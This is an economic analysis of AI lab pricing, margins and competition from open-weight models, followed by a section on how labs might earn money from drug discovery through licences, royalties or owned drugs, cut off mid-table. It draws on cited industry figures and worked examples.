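Switching between models is technically easy. Dubach (2026), in *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, points out that nearly every provider accepts requests in the format OpenAI introduced, so changing models can take two lines of code. Free software such as LiteLLM connects a company to more than 100 providers through one setting. The main exception is a model that a provider has customised for one client, because the client cannot take it elsewhere. Dubach also cites figures from Perplexity, which sells access to many models, showing that its largest business customers use 30 models on average. These customers are not typical, because they chose a product designed for mixing models.

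Some large companies have already turned to open-weight models. In a report of 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that American companies were adopting Chinese ones because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to adapt. The chairs regard this as a security risk. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. This means that well-known companies with plenty of engineers already find these models good enough for some of their work, but it doesn't show how much spending has moved to them.

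Anthropic's slowdown in the third quarter of 2026 is harder to interpret. Mowshowitz attributes it largely to a weak period in the practical quality of its models. Users disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, Claude Fable had problems over data retention, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Some observers also blamed seasonal effects. Price cuts explain little of the slowdown, since adding back the $600 million they cost would raise the quarter's growth only from 47% to about 52%, far below the previous quarter's 144%.

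But growth of 144% a quarter could not have continued for long. OpenAI, which supposedly had the better models, grew at about the same rate as Anthropic and added fewer dollars. I think the quarter is weak evidence that new spending follows whichever model is best at the time, and no evidence that existing customers left in large numbers. Mowshowitz expected Anthropic's growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

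### Why customers still pay for the newest model

The newest model abilities have stayed expensive even as older ones have become much cheaper. According to Watkins, OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in 2021, and three years later other models matched it for six cents. Yet OpenAI's first reasoning model also launched at $60. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark has risen 3- to 18-fold a year, because frontier models are larger and reason for longer. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress came with higher spending per question.

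Customers pay more for the newest model because a failed task can cost them far more than the tokens do. Suppose a company saves $200 of an engineer's time whenever an agent fixes a software fault. The newest model succeeds 60% of the time and costs $5 per attempt, while last year's succeeds 40% of the time and costs $0.50. After subtracting the cost of the attempt, the newest model saves an average of $115 and the older one $79.50, so the company should choose the newest even though it costs ten times as much. If an open-weight model then reaches 60% at $0.50, the company no longer has a reason to pay $5.

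For simple tasks, companies have no reason to pay more for a more capable model. If two models both sort customer emails correctly 98% of the time, a company will choose the cheaper one from the start. Interconnects therefore expects open-weight models to gain share in repetitive automation. Another issue of Interconnects says many users still pay for the most intelligent model, even though open models have improved, because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

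Total bills rise even where the price per token falls, because agents use so many tokens. At each step of a job, an agent sends the model everything it has read so far. If a job takes 20 steps and each adds 10,000 tokens, the model has to process 2.1 million tokens, although the final record is only 200,000 tokens long. Providers partly offset this by charging less for repeated text, and Moonshot takes 90% off. Watkins cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a study of software tasks that found they use about a thousand times as many.

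Uber's technology chief said in April 2026 that the company had spent its AI budget for the whole year in four months, after a coding agent spread to 5,000 engineers. The agent cost $500 to $2,000 per engineer each month, or $2.5 million to $10 million in total. Demand for tokens is even stronger among users who don't have to pay. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI's own researchers were doubling their use of coding agents roughly every month in autumn 2026, measured at the prices customers pay.

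Dubach thinks the labs' hold on demanding customers will not protect them, and compares them to American steelmakers. From the 1960s, small mills using electric furnaces took over rebar, the cheapest kind of steel. The large producers willingly gave up rebar, which earned them little, and concentrated on better products. The small mills then moved up to structural steel and sheet metal, until the large producers had no better product left to move to. The comparison works for tasks that already exist, but it is weaker for the industry as a whole, because steelmakers could not invent a new top grade every few months, as AI labs have done so far.

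Watkins describes two scenarios. In the first, open-weight models follow the frontier within 12 months and the frontier is only marginally better for practical work, so model intelligence becomes a commodity. In the second, the frontier stays at least 18 months ahead and the best models remain an advantage. Every current estimate of the lag is under a year, which fits the first scenario, but customers' willingness to pay for the newest models fits the second. Watkins sees the labs' push into agents, per-user licences and workplace software as an attempt to use models that lose value quickly to win customers who will find it hard to leave. To avoid being locked in, he advises companies to sign contracts of no more than 12 months for capabilities that will soon be cheap.

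## What happens to a lab's margin when its rivals catch up?

Once rivals' models are equally good, competition pushes a lab's price down towards marginal cost (the cost of serving one more request), as it did for the two sellers of contract checking. That cost is mostly compute, so the lab has little revenue left after paying for compute to fund staff and new models. A lab with a better model can charge more, by an amount that depends on what buyers would lose by using the next best one.

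### What a quality lead is worth

Buyers care about the whole cost of getting a job done, of which the model is only a part. The most a leading lab can charge is therefore:

*leader's price = rival's price + value of the extra quality to the buyer*

Suppose an insurer has AI draft its claims reports and pays employees $60 an hour to correct them. A rival lab's model costs $2 a report and leaves two hours of corrections. The leading lab's model leaves one hour, so the insurer will pay up to $62 a report for it. If the leading lab spends $6 a report on compute, it can keep up to $56.

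Then the rival releases a model whose drafts need an hour and ten minutes of corrections. The leader's advantage is now worth $10, so the leader can charge at most $12 and keep $6. Once the rival catches up completely, the leader can charge at most $2, which is less than its own cost of $6. It then has to find a cheaper way to run its model or lose the customer, even though the model is as good as before.

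The price a lab can charge is limited by whichever rival offers the buyer the best deal. In the earlier example of software faults, the newest model was worth up to $40.50 an attempt compared with last year's, yet it sold for $5. A lab cannot charge $40.50 if another lab sells an equally good model for $5. A large lead over open-weight models therefore earns a large margin only if few closed models are equally far ahead.

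Buyers also gain different amounts from the same model. Suppose that, compared with the rival, the better model saves $60 of labour on 100 of 1,000 tasks, $20 on 300 and $1 on the rest. The rival still charges $2 per task, and the leader's cost is still $6. At a price of $62, the leader sells 100 tasks and makes $5,600 after costs. It does better at $22, where it sells 400 tasks and makes $6,400, and buyers keep $40 on each task where the model saves $60. The other 600 tasks go to the rival at any price that covers the leader's costs.

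*How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, reaches a similar result for a lab that faces a cheap open-weight competitor. Low-value users leave, high-value users stay, and the lab does best by cutting prices for the users in between. If the leader in the example could charge the top group $62 and the middle group $22, it would keep $10,400. Labs do something like this when they sell different models at different prices.

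*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) models the price buyers will pay for a token as *ωf(q) − δt*, where *q* is the model's quality, *t* is the number of tokens sold, and *f* rises with quality. The constants *ω* and *δ* set how strongly the price responds to quality and to tokens sold. The paper allows for diminishing returns, where each improvement in quality adds less to the price than the one before. In that case, a lab's lead over its rivals would earn less as models improved, even if the gap in quality stayed the same.

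Returns to model intelligence already seem to have diminished for simple work. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models. In late 2025, the models developers used for programming averaged 0.51 on an index of intelligence, compared with 0.32 for translation. The best model scored above 0.7, but about 90% of all tokens came from models scoring 0.6 or less.

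### A price war on Anthropic's figures

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute, which left $6.0 billion for other costs and profit. Nolan puts total operating expenses at $10.6 billion, so other costs were about $5.0 billion and operating profit was about $1.0 billion.

If prices halve while volume and compute cost per token stay the same, revenue falls to $5.8 billion, leaving $0.2 billion after compute. Anthropic would make an operating loss of $4.8 billion. If compute cost rises in proportion to tokens sold, Anthropic would have to sell 30 times as many tokens at the lower price to get back to $6.0 billion after compute.

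Labs' costs also fall over time. If the cost per token halves along with the price, revenue is $5.8 billion, compute costs $2.8 billion, and $3.0 billion remains. Anthropic would then need to double its volume to have as much left over as before.

That assumption is too simple, because an undisclosed part of the compute goes to training new models, however many tokens customers buy. If half of the $5.6 billion were for training, halving the price alone would cut the margin to $0.2 billion. But extra sales would then bring in much more than they cost to serve, so 2.9 times the volume would restore the original $6.0 billion. If the cost of serving customers also halved, the margin would first fall to $1.6 billion, because the training bill would stay the same, and doubling the volume would restore the $6.0 billion.

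| Change from Q2 2026 | Left after compute, if all compute varies with use | Volume needed to get back to $6.0bn | Left after compute, if half is training | Volume needed to get back to $6.0bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6.0bn | – | $6.0bn | – |
| Price halves | $0.2bn | 30 times | $0.2bn | 2.9 times |
| Price halves, serving cost falls by a quarter | $1.6bn | 3.8 times | $0.9bn | 2.4 times |
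| Price and serving cost both halve | $3.0bn | 2 times | $1.6bn | 2 times |

*Volume is a multiple of the tokens Anthropic sold in the second quarter.*

In the short run, even the cost of serving customers may not vary much with use. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute in the first half of 2025 and 55% of its revenue a year later. Anthropic's prospectus attributes the improvement to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity the company had already committed to.

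Fixed costs raise a company's margin as revenue grows and lower it as revenue shrinks. If customers had used a quarter less in the second quarter at the same prices, Anthropic would have had $4.5 billion left after compute with a proportionally smaller compute bill, but only $3.1 billion with the full bill. It would have made an operating loss either way.

Part of Anthropic's compute bill is flexible, because the company can leave its SpaceX contracts on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) calculates that these contracts will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, or $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic's total compute bill for the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic could leave the first contract by early April 2027 and the second by the end of May. It could shed a lot of compute within months of a downturn, but a sudden price war would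 hurt it before those cuts took effect.

Halving prices would hurt Anthropic far more than the third quarter's price cuts and discounts, which reduced its revenue by only about 3%. But the market price of a fixed level of ability halves every three to five months, and Anthropic has avoided most of that drop by replacing its models with better ones. The table is a rough guide to what would happen if it could no longer do that.

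The damage would also depend on the customer. In June 2026, before the accounts were public, PitchBook guessed that gross margins were 15% to 25% on high-volume customers who pay by the token and more than 60% on light subscribers. At a 20% margin, a 20% price cut removes all the gross profit on a customer. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from metered use, so if PitchBook is right, Anthropic has little room to cut prices on most of its sales.

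### How much more do customers buy when prices fall?

Whether volume would double depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. At an elasticity of 1, halving the price doubles the volume and leaves revenue unchanged. If the lab's cost per token also halves, its profit is unchanged too. At an elasticity above 1, cheaper tokens increase total spending. Economists call a version of this the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases its total use.

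Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity from OpenRouter data. Many hosting companies offer the same open-weight model at different prices, which change from day to day. They compared how many tokens each host sold as its price moved, which holds model quality constant. They also controlled for speed, delay and the length of text a host would accept. They had to leave out closed models because the prices of those models hardly differ between sellers.

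The sample has 32,539 observations, each covering one model at one host on one day. A simple comparison gave a price elasticity of 0.55, but better models both cost more and attract more use, so that estimate mixed the effect of price with that of quality. Comparing only hosts of the same model raised the estimate to 1.08. Also allowing for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity gave 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22, so the true value could easily be somewhat below 1.

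At an elasticity of 1.11, halving the price multiplies volume by about 2.2. If Anthropic's prices and costs both halved, it would have $6.5 billion left after compute, slightly more than it started with. At an elasticity of 0.55, volume would be only 1.5 times as high and $4.4 billion would remain, which is less than its other costs.

The higher estimate is probably too optimistic for a price war. When one host cuts its price, it gains customers from other hosts, and OpenRouter's software sends some of them there automatically. When every lab cuts its prices, the only extra sales come from people using more AI. Demirer and colleagues therefore conclude that total demand responds much less to price than their figures suggest, and that cheaper tokens would not raise total spending in the short run. They say the response could be larger over several years, because companies take time to find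 uses for AI.

Evidence from individual companies is mixed. OpenAI's 80% price cut on Luna would imply an elasticity of about 1.4 if it explained the whole tenfold rise in usage, but some of those users surely switched from other models, including OpenAI's own. Peterson cites data from Vercel, a cloud platform, showing that OpenAI's token volume on the platform nearly doubled between June and July 2026, while the value of those tokens at published prices rose by only about 15%. Their average list price fell by around 40%, so OpenAI's profit on them rose only if its cost per token fell nearly as fast.

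Lower prices for existing abilities explain only part of the enormous growth in total AI spending. Demirer and colleagues found that developers on OpenRouter paid about the same average price per token throughout 2025, even though the price of any fixed level of intelligence fell sharply, because they kept moving to better models. If that pattern holds, a lab's revenue depends more on whether it has something new to sell than on how customers respond to price cuts.

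### Can selling models stay profitable?

Pessimists expect margins to disappear when progress slows. Thomaaaskirk's blog post *Unit economics vs. the singularity* argues that switching is too easy and distillation too cheap for labs to keep the high margins of ordinary software companies. In the blogger's view, labs can stay ahead while they keep improving, but once that becomes difficult, prices will fall to the cost of compute. Anthropic might then end up closer to Walmart (a 3% profit margin) than to Microsoft (43%). A 3% margin on Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue would be a profit of about $2 billion a year, for a company that investors valued at $2 trillion.

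The revenue a lab needs to justify its valuation depends heavily on its margin. Peterson calculates that, to justify the $965 billion valuation of May 2026 for investors who want a 15% annual return, Anthropic would need revenue of $1.47 trillion in ten years' time if it kept 25% of revenue as cash, or $879 billion if it kept 40%.

One reply is that continued progress will keep renewing the lead. Kyars (2026), in *The Bridge and the Moat*, cites a US government evaluation in which the best American closed models were improving faster than the open-weight models were catching up. On Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the core of its business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, and the company says it will lose to its rivals without it.

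Customers seem to stay with a supplier that keeps up, which gives this view some support. When Anthropic released new Claude Sonnet models in 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that they mainly replaced older Sonnets and took little use from other companies' models. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, a summary of a workshop for economists, describes this as the usual pattern. On Microsoft's cloud service, most companies that used several models still gave more than 90% of their work to one.

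But progress doesn't always keep the same lab in the lead. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter's traffic at some point in 2025, and the leading model usually stayed on top for only a few months. A lab also has to pay to train each new model. Progress can therefore keep the industry's prices high without protecting any particular lab's margin.

Scarce compute could also protect margins. A lab has little reason to undercut a rival if it has no spare machines to serve the customers it would win, and *Demand for LLMs* (2025) suggests that limited capacity may prevent any one provider from capturing the market. But scarcity also raises the price of compute, so much of the benefit goes to the companies that own the machines, as Anthropic's expensive short-term rentals in the third quarter showed. The labs that gain are those with long contracts at older, lower prices,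 and their advantage would shrink as new data centres opened.

A few large labs may also avoid competing prices down to cost. Each knows that the others would match a price cut, so none has much to gain from starting one. Closed models' prices were very stable until the end of 2025. Weighted by usage, they changed in 0.9% of weeks, compared with 10.5% for open-weight models, and new versions often launched at the old price. Demirer and colleagues also found that two or three companies dominated many uses, including programming.

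Other evidence is less favourable. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that concentration in the market for running models has fallen by more than half in three years, from the equivalent of roughly two equal-sized companies to roughly five. According to Du, competition replaced technology as the driver of falling prices in May 2024, although a statistical break in the trend cannot by itself identify the cause. The large price cuts of autumn 2026 suggest that any restraint among the labs has weakened.

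Open-weight models make price restraint even harder. The number of companies hosting models on OpenRouter rose from 27 to 90 during 2025, too many to hold prices up together. At the same measured intelligence, open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones, yet their share of tokens rose from 25% to 45% by August 2025 and then fell back to 25%. Demirer and colleagues suggest that buyers value something benchmarks don't measure, or worry about privacy and support. Both would count as extra value in the pricing formula, so closed labs could charge more than benchmarks alone would justify. Peterson adds that developers may stop publishing their weights as they approach the frontier, which would remove the cheapest competitors.

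Of these defences, continued progress has the best evidence, because customers have kept moving to newer and better models. It would also be the first to fail if the pessimists were right about a slowdown.

### Why the labs are moving into finished products

A lab that expects to lose its lead needs something else that customers will pay for. A lab that expects to renew its lead still has a reason to sell more than tokens, because a single price per token leaves much of the value with buyers, like the $40 kept by those who saved an hour of work in the earlier example. A lab that sells finished services can charge insurers one price for a claims service and translators another price for a different service, even if both use the same model.

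A finished product can also make customers more expensive to lose, which adds a term to the formula:

*leader's price = rival's price + value of the extra quality + cost of switching*

If changing suppliers would cost the insurer $100,000 in retraining and new software, and it processes 10,000 reports a year, switching would cost $10 a report in the first year. So the lab could still charge $12 a report, instead of $2, after its rival had caught up completely.

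Kyars, like Watkins, expects labs to use a temporary lead to win customers and connect the models to their databases, communication channels and programming tools, which makes it hard for them to leave. PitchBook makes a similar point about Claude Code, which customers build into their systems for testing and releasing software. It estimates that half of a benchmark lead disappears within six to 12 months, but that switching costs last longer. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that cheaper tokens make it easier to compete in basic models and more worthwhile to invest in whatever ties users to one provider, so the market may swing between new competitors entering and a few companies regaining control.

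Peterson points out that finished products may bring a lab a larger share of what customers spend but a lower margin, because somebody has to install and adapt them. Anthropic has committed $100 million to training 10,000 engineers to do this work with customers. Some of the most valuable customers may also prefer to build their own AI. The robot maker Figure stopped relying on OpenAI because it needed models designed around its machines.

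Services would have to become far more profitable than they are today to support the labs' valuations. Accenture, one of the largest consulting companies, generated $10.9 billion of cash in its 2025 financial year. Under Peterson's calculation, with a 15% return and a 25% cash margin, Anthropic would have to generate about $367 billion of cash a year within ten years, 34 times as much as Accenture.

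## How could an AI lab be paid for a new drug?

A patent lets a drug company charge far more for a medicine than it costs to make, often for a decade or longer. A lab that owned part of a successful medicine would have income that a price war over tokens could not reduce. To get a share, the lab has to persuade a drug company to give it one, or take a drug through years of testing on its own.

### From target to approval

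Work on a drug usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) that plays a part in a disease. Researchers look for a compound that acts on the target, improve the compound and choose a candidate. The candidate goes through laboratory and animal tests (the nonclinical stage), then three phases of human trials. Phase 1 checks safety in about 50 people per trial. Phase 2 gives the first real evidence of whether the drug works, in about 235 patients per trial, and Phase 3 trials average about 630. The company then applies to a regulator, in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

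*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates the time, cost and chance of success at each stage, mainly from trial contracts and FDA records for 2000 to 2018. It does not cover discovery, so the first row of the table uses industry figures from BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*.

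| Stage | Time | Cash cost per drug | Chance of moving on | What AI can shorten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 2.5 to 4 years | – | – | Most of it |
| Nonclinical | 2.6 years | $11.8m | 68% | Choice of tests, but not the animal studies |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | $7.1m | 60% | Paperwork and analysis |
| Phase 2 | 2.8 years | $21.0m | 36% | Paperwork and analysis |
| Phase 3 | 3.2 years | $89.3m | 66% | Paperwork and analysis |
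| FDA review | 1.4 years | $2.6m | 88% | Drafting the application |

The stages overlap, so a drug takes just under ten years from the start of nonclinical tests to approval. Multiplying the odds of passing each stage gives a candidate an 8.5% chance of being approved. Developing an approved drug costs $173 million in cash, including studies after approval. The cost rises to $516 million with failed candidates included, and to $879 million after also counting the return that investors could have earned elsewhere. Other estimates range from $314 million to $4.46 billion.

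The odds seem to have worsened since. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* puts the chance of approval for a drug entering Phase 1 at 6.7% for 2014 to 2023, about half of what Sertkaya and colleagues' figures imply. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) gives 10% as the industry's usual benchmark.

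AI has made the most difference to discovery. Across 22 drug candidates, Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company built around AI, took 12 to 18 months to go from starting a project to choosing a candidate. Cutting discovery from four years to 18 months would shorten the whole process of developing a drug from about 14 years to about 11. But the later stages are getting slower. Development times in 2025 matched the longest of the past decade, partly because trials took longer to enrol patients (Roland, 2026, *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*).

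Savings before human trials are still worth more than the cash spent at that stage suggests. Nonclinical work is about 7% of the cash cost of an approved drug but 40% of the full cost, because a company also pays for this work on every candidate that later fails and waits longest to earn the money back.

There is less evidence on whether AI improves a drug's odds of success. Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs succeeded in Phase 1 and 4 of 10 in Phase 2, as cited in *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*. IQVIA, a research firm, used a different sample of small biotechnology companies. It found that programmes using AI had a 75% success rate in Phase 1, well above that of similar companies without AI, but found no difference in Phase 2. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* suggests this is because Phase 1 mostly tests whether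 the molecule is safe and behaves as intended in the body, which AI is good at predicting, while Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which AI has not made much easier to predict.

Even the Phase 1 result may overstate how well AI does. Norstella notes that companies increasingly stop a drug early if it lacks the biological effect they want, which lowers the measured success rate. A young company with few other drugs has more reason to continue the trials. The Phase 2 result, 4 successes out of 10, is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 12% and 74%.

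### Licences, partnerships and ownership

The simplest arrangement is a software licence, under which the lab gets paid whether or not any drug succeeds. *Novo looks to Anthropic's AI models to 'supercharge' drug development* (Jensen, 2026) reports that Novo Nordisk will use Claude Science, Anthropic's research workbench. *AI大厂进军医药，但资本市场等不了十年* (2026), an analysis from the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that Bristol Myers Squibb is giving Claude to tens of thousands of employees. However, the lab faces the same price competition on these licences as on any other sale of tokens.

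In a research partnership, the AI company designs molecules for a drug company's targets. It receives an upfront payment at signing, milestone payments when a drug passes agreed stages, and a royalty on sales. Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of Google DeepMind and belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet, works this way. Google counts as an AI lab here because the incumbents are the drug companies.

Fortune (2024) reported that Eli Lilly agreed to pay Isomorphic $45 million upfront, up to $1.7 billion in milestones, and royalties rising to a low double-digit percentage of sales. The upfront payment was only 2.6% of the maximum before royalties. Under a parallel agreement, Novartis paid Isomorphic $37.5 million upfront, or 3% of a possible $1.24 billion before royalties. AstraZeneca paid the Chinese drug company CSPC an even smaller share upfront, $110 million of a possible $5.33 billion.

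The remaining 97% or so is worth much less than its face value. If all $1.7 billion of Lilly's milestones depended on approvals ten years away, each with a one-in-ten chance, they would be worth about $66 million today to an investor who wants a 10% annual return. In reality, some payments come earlier and others may come only after large sales, but the milestones would still be worth far less than $1.7 billion.

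Isomorphic has since signed more partners. Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a collaboration with Johnson & Johnson in January, covering several targets and types of drug. In November it agreed to design small-molecule cancer drugs for Merck in exchange for an undisclosed upfront payment, milestone payments and royalties. Morningstar's *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration* (2026) reports that Isomorphic may also pay part of the development costs in return for a higher royalty.

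The furthest a lab can go is to own the drug. It finds its own candidate, pays for the tests, and either sells the drug itself or licenses it to a drug company later. Anthropic has taken steps in this direction. *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers* (Ellis-Taitt, 2026) lists its purchases of the startup Coefficient Bio, for a reported $400 million in shares, and Mithril Medicine, a one-person rare-disease company. In October 2026, Anthropic announced its own drug discovery efforts.

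### What OpenAI has proposed

OpenAI has talked about sharing in customers' discoveries since January 2026, when Friar raised the idea at a panel in Davos, according to The Information. Friar has also described, on the company podcast, taking a share of a drug's sales. On 3 February OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed covering a drug company's AI costs and then getting "some royalty", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026). He added that OpenAI had no such partnerships at the time.

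Friar made a milder pitch in July. In Axios' *OpenAI's CFO pitches a new way to measure AI's value* (2026), she urges finance chiefs to compare the value of the work AI completes with the cost of producing it, rather than simply buy the cheapest model. Axios points out that this suits OpenAI, whose models are among the most expensive. Her argument supports paying more per token, not giving OpenAI a share of drug sales. OpenAI's purchase of Orchestra Bio in October also suggests a focus on selling software. Orchestra's platform helps companies coordinate drug programmes, and OpenAI is combining it with Rosalind, its models and tools for life scientists.

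Charging for outcomes is much harder with drugs than with support requests. A customer knows within minutes whether an agent has dealt with a complaint, and the agent has done most of the work. With a drug, the lab would wait ten years for an outcome that depends mostly on trials run by others.

Albergotti (2026), in *Why OpenAI’s drug royalties proposal won’t work*, dismissed the idea the day after Altman's remarks. The pricing formula for models gives a good reason to agree with him. A royalty is another way to pay for a model, so a drug company will not give up a royalty worth much more than the price of a rival's model unless the lab's model is much better. A biotechnology company short of cash might still accept. But companies confident in their drugs would rather pay for the tokens and keep all the sales revenue, so a lab offering free AI in exchange for royalties would tend to attract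 weaker projects.

### What a royalty is worth today

Suppose a drug has sales of $1 billion a year for ten years, starting ten years from now, and the lab has a 5% royalty. If the drug succeeds, the lab receives $50 million a year, or $500 million in all. Money that arrives later is worth less, because the lab could have invested it in the meantime. At a 10% discount rate, the first payment, in eleven years' time, is worth $17.5 million today, and the last, in twenty years' time, is worth $7.4 million. All ten add up to about $118 million. The drug has only a one-in-ten chance of approval, so:

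*value today = 1/10 × (50/1.1¹¹ + 50/1.1¹² + … + 50/1.1²⁰) = about $12 million*

Anthropic's customers paid it that much every hour and a half in the third quarter of 2026. A 12% royalty, perhaps near the top of the Lilly range, would be worth $28 million.

Suppose the lab owns the drug outright and keeps half of sales after paying to make and market it. That is $500 million a year, worth about $118 million today after the same discount and odds. The lab also pays for each stage of testing, but only if the drug passes the one before, so the chance of paying is 68% for Phase 1, 41% for Phase 2 and 15% for Phase 3. Using Sertkaya and colleagues' costs and odds, the expected bill is $39 million, or $25 million at today's value. That leaves the drug worth about $93 million, nearly eight times as much as the royalty.

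| Assumption | 5% royalty | Drug owned outright |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $12m | $93m |
| On the market two years sooner | $14m | $114m |
| Phase 1 success of 75% instead of 60% | $15m | $119m |
| Phase 2 success doubles, from 36% to 72% | $24m | $205m |
| Norstella's lower odds for the human trials | $5m | $32m |

*In the second row, the time saved comes before the human trials, so the lab pays for them sooner. The ownership figures leave out discovery costs, tax and any studies after approval.*

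AI seems so far to have sped up the early stages of drug development and improved Phase 1 results, and these gains add a few million dollars to the royalty's value. Doubling the Phase 2 success rate would roughly double that value.

Owning the drug is also riskier. A royalty is never worth less than zero, but an owned drug would lose money on average if it would sell less than about $213 million a year. Even at $1 billion a year, it would lose money if trials cost five times Sertkaya and colleagues' estimate, as the highest published figure implies. A lab could spread the risk over dozens of drugs, as large drug companies do, but it would then need trial staff and billions of dollars long before the first sale.

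### Why drug companies have the stronger position

By the same arithmetic, a drug that has passed Phase 2 is worth about $1.2 billion, compared with $93 million when its nonclinical tests began. It now has a 58% chance of approval and only three and a half years to wait. Most of the increase comes from finding out that the drug works, and it goes to the owner who paid for the trials. An AI company that sells a molecule before the tests therefore gives up most of this increase.

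AI also seems to be making tests scarcer relative to ideas. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. But 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

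Nearly half of the scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. The share was highest in health and life sciences, where checking often means running a laboratory experiment (Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, interviewed Codreanu about the results). About half of the scientists also said that AI steered them towards safer projects, which would not help a company looking for a new kind of medicine.

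The survey has weaknesses. Google, which sells AI to scientists, led it. Hall (2026), in *AI is giving scientists more ideas than they can test*, notes that the survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. The scientists also reported their own time savings, and they work in every field of science, so the figures do not measure drug companies directly. Still, you would expect a shift towards testing if one part of a process becomes much faster than the others. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, describes a project in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of the time. Doing both a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5%.

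Robots will not remove the bottleneck soon. The Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that automated laboratories are mostly limited to certain chemistry experiments, that animal work is much harder to automate, and that the equipment can be prohibitively expensive.

Drug companies also own data that the labs cannot buy or scrape. Huxiu emphasizes their unpublished data on compounds that proved toxic or ineffective. Journals mostly print successes, so a model trained on public papers has few failures to learn from. In the Merck deal, Isomorphic's system will run on data that Merck provides. Merck also handles animal tests, human trials, manufacturing and sales, which leaves Isomorphic with only one step.

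Trial networks and experience with regulators are specialised assets in Teece's sense, because a drug company builds them up over decades. The AI models are easier to replace. Huxiu expects large drug companies to buy from several AI suppliers at once and combine the results with their own data, so that no single supplier can demand much. It cites a Wall Street Journal article that also concluded that drug companies would gain most.

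### What would shift power to the labs

The labs would gain most from proof that their drugs do better in Phase 2. Drug companies would then have to compete for the candidates, and could not get the same results by buying a cheaper model. That proof will take time, because reliably telling a 50% success rate from the usual 30% or so would require more than 40 completed Phase 2 programmes, and Jayatunga and colleagues found only ten.

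The better results would also have to be hard to copy. A lab that sells a general model to everyone gives every drug company the same advantage, and its rivals can catch up within months. Isomorphic is better protected because Merck receives finished molecular designs, from which a rival would learn little about the system. A lab could protect its models further by using them only for its own drugs, but it would give up the licence fees.

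Labs could also acquire the scarce assets themselves. Blekhman describes Capable, a startup in San Francisco that built a laboratory able to produce experimental data from an AI design in 24 hours. Drug design is the only one of its six modules that Blekhman counts as AI. Most of the others make compounds, check their quality and test them in cells and mice. Anthropic has been hiring biologists and building a laboratory, and plans to concentrate on diseases that drug companies neglect. Drugs for those diseases face less competition but usually have lower sales, and a lab that owns a drug with low sales would lose money on average if its trials had average costs.

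Paying for part of the trials is a middle course. Isomorphic's option with Merck would let it do this in return for a higher royalty. Isomorphic can probably afford it, because it raised $5 billion two days before the deal, according to Ellis-Taitt's newsletter.

Faster trials would also help, though mainly the owners of drugs. If AI found patients sooner or let companies run smaller trials, every drug in development would be worth more. A lab selling only software would benefit through extra demand for its tokens. Regulators are preparing for more use of AI, and Roland notes that the FDA has published draft guidance on how companies may use it in their applications.

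Buying a drug company would be the quickest way for a lab to get the data, the trial staff and the sales force. Ellis-Taitt reports that Edward Kliphuis of the investment firm Sofinnova expects a frontier lab to do so in 2027. The price would already include what those assets earn today, so the lab would profit only if its models made the company's drugs succeed more often, or reach patients sooner, than the sellers expected.

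## What have the labs achieved in drug discovery so far?

By mid-November 2026, none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Isomorphic Labs had announced a human trial of its own drug. Their results come from cells, mice and office work, but a drug gains most of its value by passing Phase 2 trials. The AI-designed drugs that have done well in patients belong to specialist firms and to the drug companies that bought them from those firms.

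### Anthropic's six partners

Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes several months of joint research with six organisations. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *アンソロピック、Claudeによる創薬研究の途中経過を公表 6社と共同研究、筋ジストロフィー薬は自社で開発* (2026), describes the results for each partner.

| Partner | What Claude did | Result | Compared with | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
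| BigHat Biosciences | Proposed changes to two antibody fragments | Binding more than 10 times stronger | The original molecules | Laboratory measurement |
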